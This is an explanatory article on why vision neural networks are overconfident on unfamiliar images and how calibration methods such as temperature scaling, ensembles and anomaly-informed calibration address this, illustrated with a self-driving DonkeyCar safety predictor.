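# Overconfidence of vision models on unfamiliar images, and confidence calibration informed by anomaly detection

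## Predicting safety from camera images, and what calibrated confidence means

Safety prediction from images is a task in robotics and machine learning in which one program steers a machine with a camera, such as a car or a drone, and another estimates from the camera's images how likely the machine is to stay safe over the next few moments. Both programs are typically neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers to examples. The estimate is useful only if people and other software can trust the stated probability, but neural networks tend to report probabilities higher than the rate at which they are right, especially on images unlike their training examples. Anomaly-informed calibration is one remedy, which measures how unusual the current image is and lowers the reported probability accordingly, without changing the network.

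### A car with two networks

Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, worked with a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car with a front-facing camera, on an indoor track about 20 metres long with sharp turns. The software shrinks each camera frame to 64 by 64 pixels. A controller network turns the frame into a steering and throttle command. A second network, the safety predictor, uses the same frame to estimate the probability that the car will be safe $k$ steps later, with $k$ anywhere from 1 to 50. During data collection, an overhead camera tracks a coloured marker on the car, and a frame counts as unsafe if the car has strayed from its line by more than a set distance.

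Suppose someone darkens the room. The frame is nearly black and the car is drifting towards the edge of the track, but the safety predictor still outputs 0.98. The controller is steering badly and, separately, the predictor is giving the wrong probability. The predictor doesn't steer the car, so its error does harm only through whatever depends on its output. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), an earlier paper from the same University of Florida group, mentions handing control to a human or switching to a fallback controller as possible uses of a reliable safety probability, but leaves both outside its scope.

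Some notation makes the separation exact. Write $x_t$ for the car's true state at step $t$ (its position and velocity), $y_t$ for the camera image and $u_t$ for the command. Then

$$y_t = o(x_t), \qquad u_t = h(y_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

The function $o$ represents the camera and the lighting, $h$ is the controller, and $f$ represents the physics of the car. There are no explicit formulas for $o$ or $f$, so the safety predictor $g$ uses only images, and $g(y_t)$ approximates the probability that $x_{t+k}$ is safe given $y_t$. A probability is a more sensible output than a yes or no because the image does not fully determine whether the car will be safe. For instance, a single frame does not show how fast the car is moving, so the same image can precede either a clean turn or a departure from the track.

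### Confidence and calibration

Inside the network, the last quantity before the output is an unrestricted number $z$, the logit. The sigmoid function squashes it into a probability, and the logarithm of the odds undoes the squashing:

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The 0.98 in the dark room corresponds to odds of 49 to 1 and a logit of about 3.89. A probability of 0.999 corresponds to a logit of about 6.9.

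Confidence is the probability a model attaches to its own prediction. The DonkeyCar predictor labels an image "safe" when its output $p$ is at least 0.5 and "unsafe" otherwise, so an output of 0.03 means "unsafe" with confidence 0.97. With two possible labels, confidence defined this way is never below 0.5. Some researchers use the probability of one fixed label instead. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Classifier Calibration* that the two conventions can give different error figures even with only two labels.

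A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition for classifiers. With $Y$ the true label, $\hat Y$ the predicted one and $\hat P$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model's confidence is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, apply the same standard to safety forecasts, so events forecast with probability $p$ should happen about a fraction $p$ of the time. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its predictions that are correct, and underconfident when its confidence is below that share.

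Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain may still have been good if the day stays dry, and checking it requires counting how often it rained over many days with the same forecast. Meteorologists were already counting this way a century ago. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

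The probability in the definition is also an average over some population of cases, so a calibrated predictor can become overconfident when the population changes, even if the network doesn't. For example, if the car's predictor outputs 0.98 on a thousand frames with the lights on and is right on 980 of them, it is calibrated on those frames. If it then outputs 0.98 on a thousand dark frames and is right on only 600, it is overconfident on the dark frames.

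### Conditions unlike the training data

In-distribution inputs resemble the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. A distribution shift is a change between the conditions a model was trained in and those it is used in. For a camera-driven car, it can arise in several places.

Darkness, fog and a blurred lens change the image, $o$ in the notation above, but not the car or the track. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) class such cases as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$ in their notation, changes but the relation between an input and its correct label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

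A steering bias or a processing delay changes the dynamics, $f$. A worn servo may pull the wheels to one side, or an overloaded processor may leave the controller acting on an old frame. The images look ordinary at first, but a view of the track that used to precede a safe turn may now precede a departure. Because the relation between the image and the future outcome has changed, dynamics faults are difficult for a predictor that takes only images, and they do not fit the textbook description of covariate shift.

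Another case is semantic shift, in which an image contains a new kind of object or scene. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a car whose training images came from city streets. The picture may be bright and sharp, but its content is unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate that an image can be OOD for the model whether or not it is within the domain the car was designed for. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside it, but with only a handful of training images, the model may never have learned to recognize it.

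### Measuring the gap

Nobody can check calibration at each exact confidence value, because a finite test seldom contains two predictions at, say, 0.9731. The usual way round this is to group predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

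Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ the share that were correct and $\mathrm{conf}$ the mean confidence. Take 20 invented predictions in three bins of equal width:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.67 | 5 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 |
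| 0.67–0.83 | 5 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 10 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.50 × 0.26 = 0.13 |

The ECE is 0.15. Almost all of it comes from the top bin, where the model is badly overconfident. In the lower two bins, the model is slightly underconfident. The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence because the formula discards the sign of each gap.

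The ECE also depends on the bins. With all 20 predictions in one bin, the mean confidence is 0.81, the share correct is 0.70 and the ECE is 0.11, because the small underestimates now cancel part of the large overestimate. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. The same predictions in ten bins give 0.18, or 0.24 if the one prediction of exactly 0.70 goes into the higher bin instead of the lower one. Binning affects ECE less in larger tests, but it still has an effect, so ECE figures are best compared using the same binning and test data. Guo and colleagues and the DonkeyCar study both use 15 bins.

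A model can have a low ECE and still predict safety poorly. In the DonkeyCar data from normal driving, 52.5% of frames are safe. A predictor that ignored the camera and always output 0.525 would have an ECE of about zero on those frames, but it could not tell safe moments from dangerous ones.

### Ranking is a different skill

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures what the constant predictor lacks. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Consider four frames and two predictors:

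| Frame | What happened | Predictor A | Predictor B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | safe | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | safe | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 3 | unsafe | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 4 | unsafe | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Predictor A ranks the safe frame above the unsafe one in all four possible safe-unsafe pairs, so its AUROC is 1. But its average confidence in "safe" is 0.96, and only half the frames were safe, a gap of 0.46. Predictor B is perfectly calibrated on these frames but has an AUROC of 0.5.

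Medical statisticians have long distinguished between how well a model ranks patients by risk and how well its probabilities are calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider an ovarian cancer model with an AUROC of 0.91. They note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of models came with a measure of ranking and only 36% with a measure of calibration.

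In work on anomalies, AUROC can measure two different things, and the figures are easy to confuse. One is how well a safety predictor ranks safe frames above unsafe ones. The other is how well an anomaly score ranks unusual frames above normal ones, regardless of whether the frames are safe.

### Temperature scaling

Ordinary temperature scaling is the simplest repair for miscalibration, and the baseline for most others. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the sigmoid:

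$$q = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. With $T = 2$, the logit of 3.89 becomes about 1.95 and the 0.98 becomes 0.875. The order of the outputs never changes, and nothing crosses 0.5, so accuracy and AUROC stay exactly as they were. That is a safeguard and a limit. No temperature would bring predictor A's scores for the two unsafe frames below 0.5. (Platt scaling, an older relative, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, and so can move outputs across the line.)

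To choose $T$, an engineer freezes the network, runs it on labelled data kept out of training, and picks the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood. With $y_i = 1$ for a safe outcome and 0 for an unsafe one, this is

$$L(T) = -\sum_i \bigl( y_i \ln q_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i) \bigr).$$

The logarithm makes the loss large for confident mistakes. An output of 0.98 for "safe" gives a loss of 0.02 when the car stays safe and 3.9 when it does not. Suppose every output on the held-out data is 0.98 and 90% of those frames turn out safe. The average loss is then about 0.41. The best temperature, about 1.77, turns 0.98 into 0.90 and reduces the average loss to about 0.33. Real data contain a spread of logits, so the best single $T$ is the one that minimizes the average loss over all of them.

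Guo and colleagues applied the method to modern neural networks and found it surprisingly hard to beat. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the one-parameter form to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. They also point out that if the held-out set is so small that the model makes no mistakes on it, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the procedure makes an overconfident model even more overconfident. Requiring $T$ to be at least 1 prevents this.

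The more serious weakness is the assumption, which Guo and colleagues state openly, that training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that for a long time most calibration research also tested its methods under that condition. The fitted temperature reflects how overconfident the network was on the held-out frames. In the car example, $T = 1.77$ was fitted with the lights on. If the network still produces a logit of 3.89 in the dark, the scaled output is still 0.90, and if only 60% of those frames turn out safe, the remaining gap is 30 points. Closing it would take a temperature of about 9.6. Fitting one temperature to an equal mix of light and dark frames does not help much. The result is about 3.5, which gives 0.75 everywhere, 15 points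 too low with the lights on and 15 too high with them off, even though the ECE over the pooled frames would be zero.

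## Why neural networks are confident about images unlike their training data

Temperature scaling cannot correct the error in the dark room if the network still produces large logits there. Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanation for large logits on unfamiliar inputs: the geometry of the network far from its training data, the loss minimised in training, the form of the output, and the features the network extracts from an image. All four can apply at once, and the evidence for them varies in strength. The geometric explanation has been proved as a theorem, but the theorem applies poorly to photographs.

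### Straight lines far from the data

Many image classifiers alternate linear steps with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1.

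The proof is short. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. While the pattern of ons and offs stays the same, every step in the network is linear, so the logits are

$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ depend only on the pattern. Each pattern holds throughout one region of the space of inputs. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it.

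Now move outwards from the origin through $x$, along the points $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ growing. The path cannot leave a region and come back, because the region is convex. Since the regions are finite in number, the path must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l),$$

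with $v_k$ the $k$-th row of $V$. This is a straight line in $\alpha$. If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its lead over every other class grows without bound. A classifier with several classes turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum. The probability of class $k$ is therefore

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \ne k} e^{-(f_k - f_l)}},$$

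and this tends to 1 as the gaps grow.

With two classes, softmax confidence is the sigmoid of the gap between the larger and smaller logits. For example, if the gap equals the scale factor $\alpha$, confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 10$. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so confidence reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$ instead, but at any fixed temperature it still approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

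The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in the outer regions, which Hein and colleagues expect to hold for any normally trained network. The architecture matters more. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size for each input, keeps the later logits bounded, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Batch normalisation, which rescales by averages from the training data, does not guarantee this. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves boundedness for networks with a single normalised layer, within a theory that treats networks as extremely wide. But a bounded logit can still be large, and a bound of 10 would allow a confidence of 0.99995.

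### Pixels have a limit

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image whose brightest value is 0.5 can at most double in brightness. Darkening an image shrinks its raw pixel vector. A completely black image is the zero vector, where the logits depend only on the constants (biases) that the network adds at each layer, and the theorem gives no information about those. Software often subtracts an average brightness before the image enters the network, which moves black away from the origin, but only by a fixed, modest distance. The theorem applies to inputs that move endlessly along a straight line, so it does not explain why a predictor is confident about dark images.

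Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, so they tested what happens within the range of valid pixel values. They took random noise and increased the scale factor until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. They then clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values. Across four training sets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting valid images still produced a confidence above 95%. However, at a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of uniformly random values to 1, so the closest thing a camera produces is a badly overexposed frame.

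Real photographs from a different dataset had a milder effect. The CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence fell from 0.95 on its own test images to 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which is still far too high because none of its ten classes could be right.

This kind of fall may be usual. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and measured their outputs on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The outputs drifted towards a constant, close to the best single answer a network could give if it ignored its input. For a classifier, that answer is the proportions of the labels in the training data. They propose that the later layers of a network respond strongly to a small set of directions, and that the signal from training images lies along these directions while the signal from an unfamiliar image mostly does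 not. The unfamiliar image's signal then shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine the output. They measured this shrinkage in trained networks and proved a version of it for simplified ones. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images deliberately altered to cause an error), and they do not yet know in general when the drift will occur.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had already argued that low-dimensional pictures mislead people about unfamiliar inputs. On a two-dimensional plot, the obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training point, which is the case the theorem covers. An unfamiliar photograph instead has different patterns at the same scale as the training images. Its last-layer features tend to be weaker, which lowers softmax confidence in the same way as a higher temperature.

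A network's confidence can fall on unfamiliar images while its accuracy falls much faster, leaving it more overconfident than before. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that an ordinary 50-layer network had 95% accuracy and an ECE of about 4 points on clean CIFAR-10 images. On corrupted versions (noise, blur, fog and so on), its accuracy was 75% and its ECE about 23 points. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, and it comes close to that limit when a network is overconfident at nearly every confidence level. If that was true of this network, its mean confidence fell by about 2 points while its accuracy fell by 20.

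The constant output may also be confident. A DonkeyCar predictor that reverted fully to the label mix of normal driving would output 0.525 in the dark, which is suitably uncertain. If 95% of the training frames had been safe, it would output 0.95. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which reconciles the runaway outputs with the constant ones, warns that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a runaway output because it arouses less suspicion.

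### An extra class that wins far away

Because the runaway logits follow from the structure of the network, a structural change can stop them. Rashid and colleagues add one more class, meaning "unfamiliar", to the usual $K$. If $G(x)$ is the list of features in the network's last hidden layer, an ordinary class has a logit that is linear in $G(x)$. The extra class has

$$z_{K+1}(x) = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b,$$

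where the square applies to each feature separately and every weight in $w$ is positive. When the features grow, the squared term outgrows every linear one. The method, called PreLoad, comes with two guarantees. For any network with this extra class, the probability of an original class cannot tend to 1 as the scale factor grows. For ReLU networks, under conditions like those of the original theorem, the extra class has the highest probability far enough out along almost every direction.

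To see how far is far enough, suppose one feature equals $\alpha$, two ordinary classes have logits $\alpha$ and 0, and the extra class has logit $0.1\alpha^2 - 5$.

| Scale factor $\alpha$ | Confidence in the leading ordinary class, two classes only | The same with the extra class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | 0.08 |
| 20 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 0 |

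The extra class becomes the highest-scoring class at a scale factor of about 13.7. The guarantee doesn't specify where this happens, and an image may never reach that scale.

The experiments show the same division. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted images and set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier then accepted all of the random noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000, while PreLoad accepted none. On realistic unfamiliar images, the ordinary classifier accepted 51.1% and PreLoad 6.0%. But a plain extra class without the squared term, trained on the same assorted images, did just as well, accepting 5.7%. For real pictures, the benefit seems to come from the additional training images, and the squared term matters for inputs a camera would not produce, such as the scaled-up noise.

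### Training rewards larger logits

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative log-likelihood that temperature scaling also minimises. Let $m$ be the logit gap in favour of the correct label. With two labels, the loss on one image and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \ell'(m) = -\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr).$$

The loss always falls as the gap $m$ grows. At $m = 3.89$ the loss is 0.02, and doubling the gap reduces it to about 0.0004. A network that already gets every training image right can therefore still lower its loss by doubling the weights and biases in its last layer, which doubles all the logits without changing any prediction. How much a real network's logits grow in this way depends on when training stops and on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

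Some networks assign nearly all the probability to one class. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to stop people from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10. The combined probability of the other nine classes had a median of less than one in a million, which corresponds to a logit of about 14 for the top class against the rest.

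A safety predictor can also become overconfident in this way, even though the same view of the track can precede either outcome. Camera noise makes practically every frame unique, and each frame has a hard label of 0 or 1. A large enough network can therefore learn the outcome of each frame separately, and larger logits then reduce the loss further. If an identical frame instead appeared 100 times in the training data and the car stayed safe 90 times, the loss would be lowest at an output of 0.90.

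Label smoothing can test this cause because it replaces the hard targets with softer ones. With two labels and targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the loss is lowest at a logit of 2.94, and a larger logit increases the loss. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, light smoothing reduced the 50-layer network's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 22.6 to 13.7 points, with accuracy almost unchanged. So hard labels contribute to overconfidence on unfamiliar images.

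But the advantage disappears after ordinary temperature scaling fitted on clean images, which leaves both networks with an ECE of 15.2 points. Hard labels seem to raise confidence on all images, and a single temperature can correct that. The remaining error of about 15 points appears under corruption whichever labels the network learned from, so it needs another explanation.

Zhang and colleagues also report signs that networks become more confident late in training. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 of 350, training steps that lowered the main loss conflicted more often with steps that would have improved calibration. They interpret this as the network sharpening its predictions, which is plausible, but they did not measure the sharpening itself. They also used a modified main loss designed to restrain confidence, rather than plain cross-entropy.

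### No option for "none of these"

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on. If a classifier for cars, pedestrians and cyclists is given a picture of a kangaroo, at least one of those classes must get a probability of a third or more. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces this to the closed-set assumption, which is that test data come from the same distribution as the training data and so contain no new classes.

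The requirement that softmax probabilities sum to 1 doesn't explain much of this confidence by itself, because softmax can also split the probability evenly between classes. It may matter more that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 1 and −3 give the first class a probability of 0.98, and so do logits of −9 and −13. In the second case neither class has much support in absolute terms, which might have been a useful sign that the image is strange, but softmax discards that information.

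Adding a "none of these" class is the natural repair. It works to the extent that someone can supply examples of "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans into the extra class successfully, but failed with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. (Training a network to be unsure about such examples, known as outlier exposure, depends on the choice of examples in the same way.)

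The missing option means something different for a safety predictor. Its two labels cover every outcome, because the car will end up either safe or unsafe even if the frame is dark. The network can output a value near 0.5 for a frame it cannot classify reliably, but that value would not show whether the two outcomes are equally likely or the image is unlike anything in the training data. This limitation cannot explain an output of 0.98.

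### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

A classifier needs to keep only the information that separates its classes. Li and colleagues use the example of a network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Training does not require it to learn what makes an aeroplane different from both, and if a shape in an aeroplane picture matches a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may classify the aeroplane with high confidence. Two images with the same features in the last hidden layer must get the same output, because the network computes the output from those features alone. Experiments are needed to find out how often an unfamiliar image shares its features with a familiar one.

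Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of the cats. A standard distance-based score distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. To estimate the best detection possible from the features, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. On a difficult set of new classes, this classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, even with a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate some of the images that a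 linear one cannot.

Pearce and colleagues tried to estimate how much overlapping features and excessive extrapolation by softmax each contribute to overconfidence on unfamiliar images. They scored images by the uncertainty of the softmax output and, separately, by how rare the image's features were among the training images. Averaged over five training sets, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 88.4% with the softmax score and 92.6% with the feature score. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to softmax extrapolation, and the remaining 7.4-point gap to 100% to overlap. The 7.4 points are an upper estimate of the effect of overlap, since they also include any weakness in the feature score.

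In networks pre-trained on ImageNet, both losses almost disappeared, but the unfamiliar images showed completely different subjects from the familiar ones (satellite pictures versus flowers, for instance). That made the task easier than the one Li and colleagues set. Both studies concern detection, and Pearce and colleagues state that their results have no bearing on calibration. The two studies support overlap as a cause of confident errors but do not measure how much of a calibration gap it accounts for.

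### Fine texture

Overlap can also arise when the objects are familiar but the conditions change. An image consists of slow changes in brightness, which carry the broad shapes, and rapid ones, called high frequencies, which carry edges, fine texture and noise. Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that networks use high-frequency patterns as shortcuts. A texture that predicts the class well in the training images may change with the weather or the lens, leading the network to a confident wrong answer.

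Their method reduces the network's access to those patterns during part of its training. In each epoch from 200 onwards, they pick 5% of the training images, split them into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, convert each block into frequencies and round the coefficients coarsely, so that most of the fine detail disappears. This is essentially strong JPEG compression. The filtering tends to make the network underconfident on clean images, so they add a correction. Let $g$ be the gradient of the main loss and $c$ the gradient of a calibration loss on unfiltered images. If the two conflict, meaning $g \cdot c < 0$, they replace $g$ with

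$$g - \frac{g\cdot c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c,$$

which removes the part of the training step that would make calibration on clean images worse. The main loss is dual focal loss, the confidence-restraining loss from their late-training experiment. Results for the 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| Training method | ECE, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE, corrupted images |
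| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 4.2 | 74.6 | 22.6 |
| Dual focal loss | 1.4 | 72.6 | 14.0 |
| With filtering | 11.5 | 75.2 | 9.8 |
| With filtering and correction | 0.7 | 75.2 | 6.8 |

Filtering alone lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 14.0 to 9.8, but it also raised the ECE on clean images to 11.5 because the network had become underconfident there. The improvement on corrupted images could therefore come from lower confidence everywhere rather than from better features. The last row is stronger evidence that removing texture helps, since lower confidence everywhere cannot explain good calibration on both kinds of image, and accuracy on corrupted images is 2.6 points higher than with dual focal loss alone.

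The corruption results also call for caution because the test corruptions include JPEG compression, pixelation and several kinds of blur, all of which resemble the filter, so the network has effectively trained on part of the test. Results on natural changes are therefore more informative, and they are mixed. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, filtering reduced ECE from 7.0 with dual focal loss alone to 2.6, at about the same accuracy. On tissue images from a new hospital, dual focal loss alone reduced ECE from 12.2 to 2.7, and adding filtering reduced it only slightly further, to 2.2. When the visual style changed completely, for example from photographs to clip art, ECE was 20.4 with the full method and 22.9 without it.

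These results are consistent with the texture explanation, but the experiments do not test it directly. A direct test would check whether the confident errors on shifted images disappear when the high frequencies are removed or restored. Zhang and colleagues show heat maps that highlight the animals for their network and the background for ordinary networks, but a few selected pictures are weak evidence of a general mechanism.

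### From object classifiers to a car's camera

None of these experiments used a safety predictor, so applying their results to the DonkeyCar involves some guesswork. Blur removes fine texture, so a predictor that relies on texture could well make errors on blurred images. The effect of darkness is less clear, because uniform darkening multiplies the whole image by one number and shrinks coarse and fine patterns in the same proportion. Texture would matter mainly because dim pictures have more sensor noise.

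Overlapping features may be the more likely explanation for overconfidence on dark images. Designers usually want a vision network to ignore brightness, so that it recognises a bend in the track at any time of day. Such a predictor could extract the same features from a dim frame as from a bright one, and so give both the same probability that the car stays safe, perhaps 0.98. It would have recognised the scene, but its probability would be wrong if the controller steered badly in the dark, because the predictor learned how often the car stayed safe while the controller was working properly. This is conjecture, but an engineer could test it by comparing the features of the same view under different lighting.

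At first, these explanations do not apply to a steering bias, because it changes how the car steers and not the images the network receives. Caution about unfamiliar images would not help until the car had drifted somewhere unusual.

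## How far calibration degrades under shift, and what helps without anomaly detection

Researchers have to measure how large the calibration error is on a given kind of image, because the causes of overconfidence do not determine its size. They usually train a classifier on clean photographs, damage the test photographs by known amounts and compute the ECE at each level of damage. The results depend heavily on the network's training. Several remedies reduce the error without measuring how unusual an image is.

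### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, reports an early large comparison of this kind. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet, and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set (16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities). They compared a plain network, one with temperature scaling fitted on clean images, and two methods that average several predictions (ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout). The table gives the median ECE across the corrupted versions, in per cent, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

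| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted photographs, but a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 versions had an ECE above 18% even with it. Ensembles were much better calibrated on the worst versions but not on the easiest ones, where their lower-quartile ECE was 3.1%, compared with 2.2% for temperature scaling. Doubling the number of filters in a plain network did not improve calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the ensembles' benefit did not come simply from having more parameters.

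Ovadia and colleagues also tested predictions of whether someone would click on an online advertisement, a task closer in form to safety prediction because it has only two labels. They simulated a shift by replacing some of the input categories at random. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% for the plain network to 11.3%. The ensemble ranked clicks better than the other methods at most levels of shift, but its median ECE was 10.0%, no better than the plain network's. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 8.5%. The large gains from ensembles on photographs may therefore not carry over to every two-label task.

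### How averaging softens confidence, and what it costs

An ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so in use, so that repeated passes over one image give different outputs. Test-time augmentation leaves the network alone and alters the image, for example by shifting it a few pixels or changing its brightness. All three methods average the resulting probabilities:

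$$\bar p(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(c),$$

where $p_k(c)$ is the probability of label $c$ in prediction $k$. The confidence of this average cannot exceed the average of the separate confidences:

$$\max_c \bar p(c) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_c p_k(c).$$

The averaged output has the same confidence as the networks' mean confidence when they all favour the same label, but can have lower confidence when they disagree. Suppose five networks output 0.98, 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 for "safe" on one frame. The last network predicts "unsafe" with confidence 0.70, so the mean confidence is 0.83, but the averaged output is 0.75. If all five networks output 0.98, the average is 0.98, whatever the true risk. Averaging is therefore little use against an error that all the networks share, which could easily happen in the dark room if every network learned to ignore brightness.

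| Method | Network passes per image | Networks to store | Extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | None, apart from fitting one number |
| Ensemble of $K$ | $K$ | $K$ | $K-1$ more networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $K$ | 1 | None if the network already uses dropout |
| Test-time augmentation | $K$ | 1 | None |

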